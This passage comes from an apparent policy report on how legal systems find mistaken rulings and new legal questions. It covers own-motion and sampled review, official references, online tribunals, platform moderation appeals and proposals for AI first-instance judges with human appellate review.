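Shah and Levy suggest going further if the number of cases keeps growing. One of their options is a new lower court that would handle the simplest cases mostly with AI. But they classify types of case as simple by how often people represented themselves before 2022, which is a poor guide to whether a case raises a new legal question. Their simple group includes employment discrimination, so under this classification Griggs v. Duke Power, which raised a new legal question, might have gone to the AI-based court first.

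## Review that starts without an appeal by a party

A party has to start an ordinary appeal, so fees, appeal waivers and confusing letters can keep a dispute from appellate judges. Some legal systems also allow own-motion review, which a higher body or official starts without an appeal by either party. It can cover a ruling that both sides have accepted, including a ruling on a question that neither side noticed. The main designs differ in how they choose cases and in whether a successful review changes the result for the parties or only the law.

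| Design | Who starts the review | Which cases | Effect on the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-motion review in US Social Security | The agency's Appeals Council | Random samples and cases with warning signs | Can change the result |
| Reference on a point of law in England and Wales | The Attorney General | Acquittals that raise a legal question | None |
| Appeal in the interest of the law in France and the Netherlands | The procurator general at the highest court | Rulings that the official considers wrong or unclear | Generally none |
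| Automatic review in the United States | Nobody, because statute requires it | Most death sentences and serious courts-martial | Can change the result |
| Supervisory review in China and, formerly, Russia | Senior judges or prosecutors | Final judgments they consider wrong | Can change the result |

### Random samples at the Social Security Administration

A worker who wins disability benefits at a hearing has no reason to appeal, and the Social Security Administration normally sends nobody to argue against her. Without own-motion review, few mistaken awards would be found.

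The Appeals Council, which also handles claimants' requests for review, has 60 days after a hearing decision to start a review on its own initiative. The Social Security Administration's regulation *Appeals Council initiates review* lets staff find cases by drawing random samples or by looking for issues and fact patterns that make an error more likely. The offices that pay benefits can also refer a decision that is clearly wrong or too unclear to carry out. If the Council has not finished within 110 days of the hearing decision, the claimant can receive interim payments, which she normally keeps even if she loses.

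The Council's staff checked 26,177 randomly chosen awards (1.4% of the total) in the budget years 2011 to 2015, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable Hearing Decisions* (2017). They let about four in five stand and sent most of the others back for a new decision. Of the 3,692 awards they checked in 2011, 175 (about 5%) ended in a refusal or dismissal after all appeals. The Inspector General estimated that the reviews saved $4 to $5 for every dollar they cost. But fewer than a quarter of the people whose 2011 awards the Council took up lost their claims. The reviews also caused delays: in 2014, people whose cases went back waited an average of 483 days for the outcome.

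The random samples covered only awards. The regulation allows the Council to sample refusals too, but the agency told the Inspector General that it lacked the resources, partly because so many refused claimants already asked for review. Sampling only awards misses the claimants who accept a mistaken refusal. An agency that measures success by money saved also has little reason to look for these claimants, since correcting a refusal costs money.

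The Council can act because a case raises a new legal question. The grounds for review include "a broad policy or procedural issue that may affect the general public interest", according to J. J. Keller's copy of the regulation, *Cases the Appeals Council will review*. But under the agency's manual, *Own Motion Review*, the Council should generally not act on an error that doesn't affect the conclusion. So if an adjudicator misread a rule in a case that the claimant would have won anyway, the Council would probably not act.

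The reviews can still influence the law through the agency's rule-making. Lubbers and Ray (2015), in *A Government Success Story*, report that the Council's data showed where the agency and the federal courts interpreted its policies differently, which helped officials draft new ones. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council Workloads* (2022) reports that the case-tracking data contributed to regulatory changes, including a ruling on how to evaluate claimants' symptoms. Those data also cover claimants' appeals and court cases, so it isn't clear how much the random samples contributed.

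Choosing cases by judge would find more mistakes than choosing them at random. In a separate audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General examined 275 awards by 44 judges who decided and approved unusually many claims. It estimated that 38 of the awards (14%) would have ended in a refusal or dismissal if the Council had reviewed them. That is nearly three times the rate in the random sample.

The regulation forbids the Council to select cases this way, apparently because of a programme the Council ran in the early 1980s. It reviewed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the awards made by judges who approved claims especially often. Under the original plan, judges could leave the programme once the Council had taken up only 5% of their awards for three months in a row. The judges' association sued. In *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal court criticised the pressure that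 the focus on approval rates had created, but ordered no remedy because the agency had since changed the programme.

### A randomised test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best evidence on whether sampling improves rulings comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from American veterans whose benefits claims have failed. A veteran who loses there can go to a specialised federal court. Since 1998, a team of lawyers at the Board has checked a random sample of its judges' draft decisions. If the lawyers find a legal error, they write to the judge, who can correct the draft before issuing it.

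Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, tested the programme using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board had selected 5 to 10% of the drafts at random, so the checked and unchecked decisions should have differed only because of the check. If the checks worked, veterans should have appealed a smaller share of the checked decisions, and the court should have reversed or sent back a smaller share. The study found no appreciable effect on appeals, reversals or cases sent back, and its estimates were precise.

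The Board also used the checks to calculate an accuracy rate that it reported to Congress, which gave it a reason to keep the error count low. For more than a decade, it reported a rate between 91 and 95%, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford research institute where Ho works. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as free of errors, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so that share isn't the overall error rate, but it suggests that the team and the court defined errors very differently.

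*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the programme "failed on its own terms" and that the Board used it to placate Congress. Ames had run the review office and already doubted that its work helped veterans. Because the selection was random, the main result is hard to attribute to those doubts. The result applies only to this way of checking, and a team with a stricter standard, or the power to insist on corrections, might do better.

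The Board still checks drafts in much the same way. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts sampled in 2022 under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems. Judges could ignore the team's advice, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. In many of these, the veteran's representative and the government's lawyers agreed that the Board should decide again, and no judge had to examine the case. The veteran then gets a new decision, but the court settles no legal question.

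The team counts only errors that the Board considers "undebatable". That standard protects judges' independence but excludes most novel disputes, since lawyers can reasonably disagree about a question that no court has settled. At the veterans' court, a single judge can decide a routine appeal, but a panel generally decides the case if the outcome is reasonably debatable or would establish or alter the law. Lawyers checking a sample for new questions would need to flag debatable points.

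### How large a sample would need to be

Some scholars want institutions to take more responsibility for finding their own mistakes. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process in civil courts should cover how the courts ensure accuracy across all their cases, because many litigants can't use their procedural rights. For automated decisions, *Technological Due Process* proposes partly replacing challenges by the people affected with officials' own quality checks. Either approach could correct common errors by reviewing a modest sample of cases, but finding a rare legal question requires reading many more.

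Suppose one ruling in every 1,000 raises the question of whether a forgotten transfer restarts the time limit on a debt. If reviewers draw n rulings at random from a very large pool, the chance that at least one raises it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A sample of 1,000 contains one such ruling on average but has a 37% chance of containing none.

| Chance of drawing at least one | Rulings needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 693 |
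| 90% | 2,302 |
| 95% | 2,995 |
| 99% | 4,603 |

The Inspector General used $1,384 as the cost of one Social Security review in 2011. At that price, reading 2,995 rulings would cost about $4.1 million. If reviewers recognised the question only half the time they saw it, they would need to read 5,990 rulings for a 95% chance of finding it. The Social Security samples include at least 350 cases from each region, and a sample of 350 would have only a 30% chance of containing the question.

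Targeting could make the search much cheaper. If software flagged 5% of all rulings, including 60% of those that raise the forgotten-transfer question, then 12 of every 1,000 flagged rulings would raise it. Reviewers would need to read only 249 flagged rulings for a 95% chance of drawing at least one that raises the question. That would cost about $345,000, plus the software.

But software that looks for familiar kinds of difficulty may miss an unfamiliar one. If the flagged group contained only 2% of the rulings with the question, reviewers would have to read 7,488 flagged rulings, far more than they would in a random sample. They could reduce this risk by also reading some unflagged rulings.

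A random sample is also better for estimating how many new questions the courts are missing. Suppose 2% of rulings raise a new question, though each question is rare. A sample of 2,995 would contain about 60 such rulings, enough to estimate the share to within about half a percentage point. Appellate judges could learn that many questions were going unanswered even if the sample missed the forgotten transfer.

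### Legal questions referred by an official

In England and Wales, the prosecution generally can't appeal against a jury's acquittal. But since 1972, the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, has been able to ask the Court of Appeal about a point of law that arose in a Crown Court trial ending in an acquittal. The defendant remains acquitted whatever the judges decide.

In January 2022, for example, a jury acquitted four people of criminal damage for toppling a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston in Bristol. The trial judge had let the jury consider whether a conviction would interfere disproportionately with the defendants' right to protest. The Attorney General referred the issue to the Court of Appeal, which held in September that a conviction for such significant damage could not be disproportionate, so the judge should not have left the question to the jury. The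 ruling applied to later protesters but did not affect the four defendants.

In recent years there has often been only one reference of this kind a year, or none. The Attorney General has a separate power to refer sentences that seem unduly lenient, and often uses it for more than 100 offenders a year. Those references can change the result, because the Court of Appeal can increase the sentence.

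France and the Netherlands have a broader procedure that also covers civil cases. The procurator general, a senior law officer attached to the country's highest court, can bring an "appeal in the interest of the law" after the parties have let a ruling stand. The court can then declare the ruling legally wrong, generally without changing the parties' rights.

Review without a party's appeal can settle questions that no party has a reason to raise. In 1990 the Paris Court of Appeal let a woman adopt a child whom a surrogate mother had borne for her and her husband. Everyone involved had the result they wanted, but the procurator general appealed in the interest of the law. In 1991 the Court of Cassation held that surrogacy agreements were unlawful, though the adoption remained valid.

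In a Dutch case, a doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia, relying on a written request she had made earlier. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019, and prosecutors did not appeal. The procurator general took the legal question to the Supreme Court, which ruled in April 2020 that doctors may act on such a request if they meet the other legal conditions. The ruling clarified the law for other doctors without requiring another trial for the acquitted doctor.

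The Dutch procurator general brings about ten or fewer of these appeals a year, to a court that decides several thousand cases. French civil appeals of this kind are also rare. A few appeals can be enough to address prominent controversies, but an official has to hear about a question before referring it. A judge or lawyer might report a case about surrogacy or euthanasia, but a default judgment over a $3,000 debt would probably go unnoticed.

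The official's independence also matters. The Attorney General is part of the government, while the Dutch procurator general is independent of it. During Robodebt, an Australian minister with the power to refer legal questions might well not have used it. An independent official could have referred one of the tribunal's unpublished decisions, but only after finding out about it.

Referred questions can also lack opposing arguments from two parties with something at stake. English procedure partly makes up for this by letting the acquitted person take part through a lawyer. In the United States, the Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes, so they can't answer such questions. Some state courts can. Kansas, for instance, lets prosecutors appeal on a reserved legal question after an acquittal.

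### Automatic review of death sentences and courts-martial

Most American states with the death penalty require their highest court to review every death sentence, even if the prisoner doesn't want an appeal. Arkansas did not require this when Ronald Simmons, sentenced to death there for a series of murders, refused to appeal. Another prisoner on death row, Jonas Whitmore, tried to appeal on Simmons's behalf. He argued that the state's judges compared death sentences, and that leaving out crimes as terrible as Simmons's would make his own crimes look worse. In Whitmore v. Arkansas (1990), the US Supreme Court held that this interest was too speculative to let him bring the case.

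Whitmore's argument was about a selection effect. Automatic review takes away the prisoner's choice of whether to appeal, but selection still happens earlier. A defendant who pleads guilty in return for a life sentence never enters the group sentenced to death, so even a complete set of death sentences isn't a representative sample of murder cases.

Compulsory review takes up judges' time whether or not a case raises anything new. California's Supreme Court has had hundreds of capital appeals waiting, and prisoners there have waited years just for a lawyer. This burden may be reasonable when the aim is to avoid a wrongful execution, but it would be much harder to justify for a dispute over a $2,000 deposit.

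Military courts apply automatic review to a wider range of cases. An appellate court reviews every court-martial that ends in a death sentence, a punitive discharge or at least two years' confinement, unless the convicted person waives the review, which is not allowed in a death case. For decades, the appellate judges had to read the whole record and be satisfied that a conviction was correct in law and fact, so they could find problems that neither side's lawyers had raised.

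They did this even after guilty pleas. For offences committed since 2021, Congress has required the convicted person to point to a specific weakness in the evidence before the judges reconsider the facts, though they must still examine the law. The change saves the judges work, but their review of the facts again depends on what a party notices.

### Reopening final judgments in Russia and China

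Soviet law let senior judges and prosecutors challenge a final judgment through supervisory review, and Russia kept the procedure. If the woman with the store card had won under such a system, a senior judge could have reopened her case years later and made her pay, even if the finance company never appealed.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against this practice in Ryabykh v. Russia (2003). A Russian court had awarded Anna Ryabykh compensation because inflation had destroyed the value of her savings. After the judgment became final, the president of a higher court had it reopened, and the higher court rejected her claim. The European judges held that this violated her right to a fair trial, because a final judgment would mean little if an official could have it set aside at any time. Reopening one requires a substantial and compelling reason, such as a fundamental error, and the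 possibility of two views on a legal question is not enough.

This restriction matters most in novel disputes, because a question that no court has settled usually allows two views. A higher court that reopened such a case to develop the law would take away the winner's judgment for the benefit of future litigants. An appeal in the interest of the law largely avoids this objection by leaving the judgment in place, but a party who lost because of a mistaken reading of the law gets nothing from the correction.

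Russia's 2003 civil procedure code largely replaced officials' protests with applications by the parties, with a one-year time limit. The European Court of Human Rights continued to find violations, because a party could still have a binding judgment overturned without first using the ordinary appeal. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

China still allows officials to start a retrial. A court president who finds a definite error in one of the court's final judgments can refer the case to its adjudication committee. A higher court can also retry the case itself or order a lower court to do so. Prosecutors can file a protest, which generally obliges the court to retry the case. Reopening a case can correct a serious injustice that the loser lacked the money or knowledge to challenge, but it also lets officials interfere with a result they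 dislike.

The Supreme People's Court has another way to develop the law without changing the result for the parties. Since 2011 it has published more than 200 "guiding cases", which it selects from final judgments, mostly on the recommendation of lower courts. Judges must take them into account in similar disputes. Like a law officer's reference, the system depends on someone noticing that a case is unusual.

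## Online dispute resolution and content moderation as working examples

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means negotiating, mediating or deciding disputes through a website. Several ODR systems handle thousands of small disputes a year, and people still make the binding decisions in nearly all of them. On social media platforms, by contrast, software makes many of the first decisions about which posts to remove, and people hear some of the challenges. Content moderation is therefore the closest large-scale match for a human-only appellate tier, although the platforms write most of the rules themselves.

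### British Columbia's online tribunal

The Canadian province of British Columbia opened its Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2016. It decides small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes, and some claims over road accidents, clubs, cooperatives and intimate images. A dispute the size of the store-card debt would be within the small claims limit.

Most disputes can go through four stages. A person first answers questions in the Solution Explorer, a free tool that gives legal information and sample letters. If she files a claim and the other side responds, they can negotiate on a private online platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree. If they still don't agree, a tribunal member, a human adjudicator, considers the evidence and arguments, usually in writing, and makes a binding decision.

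The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* gives these numbers for the year to March 2025:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Uses of the Solution Explorer | 35,146 |
| Claims filed | 8,806 |
| Disputes closed | 6,928 |
| of which: settlement or withdrawal | 3,740 |
| of which: default or breach of the rules | 1,097 |
| of which: refusal by the tribunal to take or resolve the claim | 493 |
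| of which: final decision by a tribunal member | 1,598 |
| Requests for a court to review a decision | 33 |

Tribunal members gave a final decision in 23% of the disputes that closed that year, and there was one request for court review for every 48 of those decisions. Many of the disputes had begun in earlier years, so these figures don't describe a single group of disputes from start to finish.

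The largest loss comes at the first step, where only a quarter of visits to the Solution Explorer led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved the problem themselves. Others may have given up or only been curious, and nobody can check because the tool is anonymous. Senior tribunal members approve its content, but it covers only the points its writers thought of. A borrower might learn from it about the time limit on old debts but not that a forgotten transfer raises an open question.

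Such a question can also disappear through default. At the Civil Resolution Tribunal, 22% of small claims in the year to March 2025 ended because a party failed to respond or broke the rules. In one month of 2026, the share was 35% (190 of 548 closed claims), according to the tribunal's monthly figures.

### How court review of the tribunal has changed

Until mid-2022, the loser in a small claim could cancel the tribunal's decision by filing a notice of objection. Either side could then start the case again in the Provincial Court. In the year to March 2022, losers filed 110 objections, equal to 12% of the final decisions in small claims, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2022/2023* (2023).

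The province abolished objections for decisions made from 1 July 2022. To challenge a decision, the losing party now has to seek judicial review from the British Columbia Supreme Court, which despite its name is a trial court below the province's Court of Appeal. Judges there generally overturn a decision only for serious errors or unfairness, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *What is a judicial review?* In the year to March 2025, there were 18 requests for review in small claims, fewer than 2 for every 100 final decisions.

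The change cut total challenges by more than 80%, but more small claims reached a court that could set a precedent, which may have helped the law develop. A Provincial Court ruling doesn't bind other judges, while a Supreme Court ruling binds both the Provincial Court and the tribunal. As the objections ended, requests for Supreme Court judicial review in small claims rose from 2 to 18 a year. Many of the earlier objections may never have led to a new hearing, because filing one was enough to cancel the decision.

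The loser of a condominium dispute at the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) could once appeal on a point of law with the court's permission. One factor in granting permission was whether the issue was important enough to need a precedent, according to the text quoted in *New Procedure for Appealing CRT Decisions* (Fitzpatrick, 2021). The tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2019/2020* says that judicial review replaced this appeal for disputes filed from January 2019. Up to March 2020, there were 48 court challenges for 854 final decisions in condominium disputes, or 5.6%. In the three years to March 2025, there were 19 challenges for 807 decisions, or 2.4%. The rate fell gradually, so the new procedure may not be the only cause.

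British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012) treats the tribunal as an expert in some types of claim. In those claims, a judge can reject the tribunal's reading of the law only if it is "patently unreasonable". This standard is better suited to correcting errors than to developing the law. If no court has settled a question, two answers may both be reasonable, and the judge can leave the tribunal's answer in place without deciding which is right. For other claims, the judge decides the legal question afresh.

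The Act also lets some new questions bypass the tribunal. A court can take over many types of claim before the tribunal decides them, and it may consider, among other factors, whether its own ruling would set a precedent. The tribunal can also refuse a claim that is too complex or might raise a constitutional question. But both routes depend on someone noticing early that the dispute is unusual, and most parties at the tribunal represent themselves.

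A few small disputes do reach senior judges. In 2022 a condominium association tried to make the owners of one flat remove an inflatable hot tub from their rooftop balcony, where the bylaws allowed little besides patio furniture. The tribunal decided that the hot tub was patio furniture, taking account of its earlier decisions, some of which had treated being easy to move as a key feature of furniture. The Supreme Court upheld the decision, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal reversed it, holding that the focus on how easily the tub could be moved led away from the ordinary meaning of the bylaw.

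The tribunal had been developing its own test for furniture over several disputes. Appellate judges examined that test only because the association continued the case after losing twice. The association was a repeat player, with the same bylaw to enforce against every other owner in the building.

People without that kind of interest sometimes go to court too. One contractor sought judicial review of an order to pay a homeowner $3,000, arguing that the homeowner had not let the contractor's expert inspect the disputed ceiling. The judge held that the tribunal had no duty to order an inspection nobody had requested, and declined to set a precedent requiring one because that could conflict with the tribunal's mandate to be quick and inexpensive. In a condominium case, however, another judge held that the tribunal may need to hold an oral hearing even if neither side asks for one. Both rulings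 developed the law on how an online tribunal should work rather than the law governing the underlying disputes.

### Internet courts, domain names and a closed EU platform

China has three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, where people can file a case, argue it and receive a judgment online. By the end of October 2019, these courts had accepted 118,764 cases and concluded 88,401, according to an article on the legal website China Justice Observer. Hearings lasted 45 minutes on average. Up to 98% of the parties accepted the first judgment, which the article describes as a sign of quality. Another article on the site reports that nobody appealed in 98.3% of the Beijing court's cases in its first year.

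These figures may make appeals look rarer than they were. If each case has two parties and only the loser appeals, an appeal by 2% of parties means an appeal in 4% of cases. If the courts also counted cases that settled or that the plaintiff withdrew, the appeal rate among decided cases would be higher still.

A case that raises a new legal question can also end at an internet court. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had made a picture with an AI image generator owned the copyright in it. The court ordered a blogger who had used the picture to pay him 500 yuan (about $70). Lawyers around the world discussed the ruling, but neither side appealed, so no higher court considered the question in that case.

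The domain-name system gives the losing party a different way to get to court. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which is part of the contract for every .com address, a trademark owner can claim that someone registered an address in bad faith. A panel of one or three people reads the written arguments and can order a transfer. The registrant can block the transfer by filing a lawsuit within ten business days.

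The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) handled a record 6,282 domain-name disputes in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO and Forum, the other main provider, together issued 8,236 decisions. WIPO has resolved more than 80,000 cases in 25 years (WIPO, 2026). None of these counts includes the lawsuits that follow, so the rate at which losers go to court is unknown.

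Such lawsuits can reverse the result. In 2000 a WIPO panel awarded barcelona.com to the city council of Barcelona. The registrant sued in the United States, and in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the council had no American trademark right to the name. The judges applied American law afresh instead of asking whether the panel's view was reasonable. WIPO panels publish their decisions and often follow earlier ones, and WIPO issues a guide to the majority views. As in maritime arbitration, frequent users benefit from this private case law, although no appellate body supervises it.

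The European Union had much less success with its ODR platform for online shoppers, which only passed complaints on. A shopper could ask a trader to agree to use an approved dispute body, but nothing happened if the trader ignored the request. According to *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which abolished the platform, it had two to three million visitors a year, but traders responded positively to only 2% of complaints. About 200 cases a year reached a dispute body.

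Those figures imply about 10,000 complaints a year, or one for every 200 to 300 visitors. Some traders may have settled directly after receiving a complaint. Even so, the EU decided that 200 cases did not justify the cost, and the platform closed on 20 July 2025. The complaint form was free and simple, but it achieved little because traders could avoid a ruling by not answering.

### Challenging a platform's decision in the EU

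A social media platform removes far more posts than people could check. Its software may compare each new picture with a bank of banned images, or estimate how likely a post is to break a rule and remove the post if the estimate is above a set threshold. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone. However, an employee who approves hundreds of suggested decisions a day may add little scrutiny.

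Users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions in this way since the Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission. American appellate courts reverse far less often, but they review decisions made by judges, while the platforms' first decisions are often quick automated guesses. As with health insurers, the reversal rate doesn't measure mistakes among the decisions that nobody challenged.

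A user who loses an internal complaint can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. The Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If users made internal complaints at a steady rate, these bodies reviewed very roughly one dispute for every 20,000 complaints, though the complaints cover more than those three platforms.

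Appeals Centre Europe covers six platforms, including YouTube and Pinterest, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre says it received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, but only about 3,300 were within its scope. When it published those figures, it had issued just over 1,500 decisions and expected to finish the rest within weeks. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reproduces a press release in which the Centre complains that few people know dispute bodies like it exist. Platforms have a legal duty to tell users about them.

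These disputes can reveal a pattern that individual users can't see. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services. A platform could use that figure to check whether its software misapplies those rules. In most disputes over suspended accounts, though, the platform didn't provide the content that had led to the suspension. A user who wins such a dispute may get her account back without the dispute body deciding what the rule means.

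### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review a small number of its moderation decisions. The Board began taking cases in October 2020. Its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, and Meta pays for it through a separate trust. Users can apply to the Board after Meta rejects their appeal, and Meta can also refer difficult cases.

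A committee of Oversight Board members chooses the cases, looking for ones that are difficult, important to many people and likely to guide future policy. The Board therefore works like a supreme court with discretionary review. By its own count, users submitted nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and it published 12 decisions, about one per 108,000 appeals. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and published more than 50 decisions. Part of the increase in decisions came from short ones in cases where Meta had already admitted a mistake.

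Even at such a low rate, an important question can reach the Board if many users raise it, because the Board needs only one suitable case. But its staff have to recognise a new question among hundreds of thousands of routine complaints.

The Board can also stop Meta from avoiding a decision by giving in. In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian woman's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of the photographs showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed such pictures for health awareness. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway in January 2021. An ordinary court would often have dismissed the case as moot.

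Meta must follow the Board's decision on the post itself, and on identical posts in a similar context where technically and operationally feasible. It must respond publicly to the Board's wider recommendations but does not have to follow them. In the breast-cancer case, the Board recommended that Meta make its software better at recognising text in pictures. Meta did so, and later reported that in one month the changes led to human review of thousands of posts that the software would otherwise have removed.

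Ordinary appeals can leave an automated rule unchanged even when nearly all of them succeed. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because a human reviewer had mistakenly added it to a bank of banned images. In total, 215 users who had posted the cartoon appealed against its removal. They won 98% of the appeals, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case.

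The human reviewers had corrected one removal at a time while the software kept making the same mistake. The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banned image whose removal users often appealed successfully. A court that used machines for first rulings could similarly check how the machines apply the law on any point where appeals often succeed. This would catch common mistakes, but not mistakes on a question that only two or three people had appealed.

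### Low stakes, private rules and self-reported figures

Because the stakes are low, these systems are a poor guide to how people would behave in a dispute over a serious injury or a million-dollar contract, but a better guide to disputes over a store-card debt or a tenant's deposit. The stakes also vary online. Someone whose joke is deleted may lose nothing, while a shopkeeper whose account is suspended may lose most of her customers, so a single appeal rate for all moderation decisions would hide large differences.

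Most of the figures also come from organisations that want to look successful. The Civil Resolution Tribunal publishes unusually detailed statistics, but only 4% of the people it invited to its latest satisfaction survey completed it. *Civil Revolution* (Sykes, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) found little independent research on the tribunal, and its own exploratory survey had 49 participants. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* points out that the EU's dispute bodies are hard to compare because they opened at different times and report on different periods. One of the bodies doesn't report how many final decisions it makes. The Commission has hired outside researchers to study the bodies, including how platforms share data with them (Tar, 2026, *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*).

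Moderation disputes rarely produce public law, because they are mostly about a company's own rules. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not to remove content that someone had reported as illegal. A dispute body that interprets those terms doesn't settle what any country's law means. The company can also change its rules at any time. In January 2025, Meta relaxed parts of its hateful conduct policy and announced that it would stop using software to look for less serious violations, without waiting for a case to reach the Oversight Board.

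## Would human appellate judges see enough new questions?

No court has published an appeal rate for rulings that a machine made on its own, so any figure for how many new legal questions would reach a human-only appellate tier is an estimate. Researchers have asked people how fair they find machine rulings and whether they would challenge one, but the answers don't show whether losing parties actually appeal. On plausible figures, human judges would probably still see the new questions that come up very often but miss most of the rare ones.

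### The case for letting machines rule first

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, David Lat proposes a pilot in which a machine would rule first in minor cases if all the parties agreed, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket, mostly on principle, and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". Lat argues that if the machine's rulings were roughly as fair as a person's, their speed and low cost would make them worth exploring. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, similarly says that AI judges need only be "at least as fair as human judges".

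Requiring consent would protect people from an experiment they didn't want, but it would also let a repeat player, such as the finance company, agree to the machine only in disputes where it liked the machine's reading of the law.

*“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a more ambitious Estonian plan. Software would read the documents in contract disputes worth up to €7,000 and decide the case, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge.

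Such a system might do the most good in disputes that no judge decides today. In 2025, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court, for *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*. One judge said that people bring about a million and a half small money claims a year, the vast majority never reach a judge, and AI could perhaps resolve a lot of them. If it did, some people who now get no ruling would get a reasoned one, and a few would have something to appeal.

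Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, points out that American procedure usually gives up accuracy only where a slight gain would cost far too much. A cheap machine that makes more mistakes than human judges is therefore hard to defend, so Hasday asks how anyone could show that a machine makes fewer. This is easy to show in baseball, where human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and even critics of the robot umpire used in the top minor league concede that it is more accurate. For courts, Hasday suggests checking how often a machine reaches the same result as the human judges who decide appeals. If it matches them more often than trial judges do, that is evidence that it is more accurate than trial judges.

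This test depends on human judges hearing appeals, and appealed cases are not a random sample of disputes. A machine could agree with appellate judges on those cases and still do badly on the rest. If its rulings led to fewer appeals, there would be fewer human decisions to check it against. When a case raises a new question, the appellate judges are also making the rule, so agreement shows only that the machine predicted their decision.

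Hasday's other argument uses the Condorcet jury theorem. If each of five judges independently has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 68% of the time, and larger groups are right more often. A machine that reproduced the majority view of all qualified judges could therefore beat a typical judge. But no judge has considered the forgotten transfer, so there is no majority view to reproduce. Hasday also imagines a society of robot appellate judges that deliberate, which would eliminate the human tier. One of the British judges said "we can't have a room of robots doing that" when describing how colleagues talk through a case before and after the hearing.

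### The worry that the law would stall

Baseball also shows how automating a decision can force a choice about the rules. Under the written rule, a pitch that clips the bottom front edge of the strike zone is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. Before a machine can call that pitch, someone has to decide whether to program the written rule or the umpires' practice. A machine that decides debt cases would also need a rule for forgotten transfers, and if no judge had supplied one, it would come from the machine's designers or its training data.

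Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warn in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) that AI judging would tend to make the legal system harder to understand, more data-based and more alienating. They add that dividing work between human and AI judges also poses challenges. The reliance on data matters most for new questions, where the law is unsettled and past rulings give an AI judge little guidance.

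According to Hasday, both Volokh and Andrew Michaels, who wrote in 2019 about AI and legal change, think legal decisions are too indeterminate for anyone to prove a machine more accurate. If they are right, an open question can have several defensible answers, and a human-only appellate tier is supposed to reserve the choice among them for people.

The law could also change without anyone choosing to change it. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge whom Lat heard speak, warns of "model drift", in which a system gradually departs from what its designers intended. After an update, borrowers might start losing cases over forgotten transfers even though no judge or legislature had changed the rule.

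An appeal to a person would not fully solve these problems. The British judges thought AI could usefully set out the facts for an appeal, but that people should find the facts in the first place, because doing so can depend on who is telling the truth. A human-only appellate tier leaves that job to the machine, and appellate judges normally accept the facts they receive. If the machine's ruling left out the $20 transfer, they would have no reason to ask about it. Crootof also describes a design in which the human appellate judge has an AI assistant. If the assistant ran on the same model as the first-instance machine, it might well repeat the machine's mistake.

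Several of the judges feared that people who rely on AI would not develop the skills to question it. Many appellate judges learn their trade in trial courts, so a system without human trial judges would have to train appellate judges some other way.

### Whether people would contest a machine's ruling

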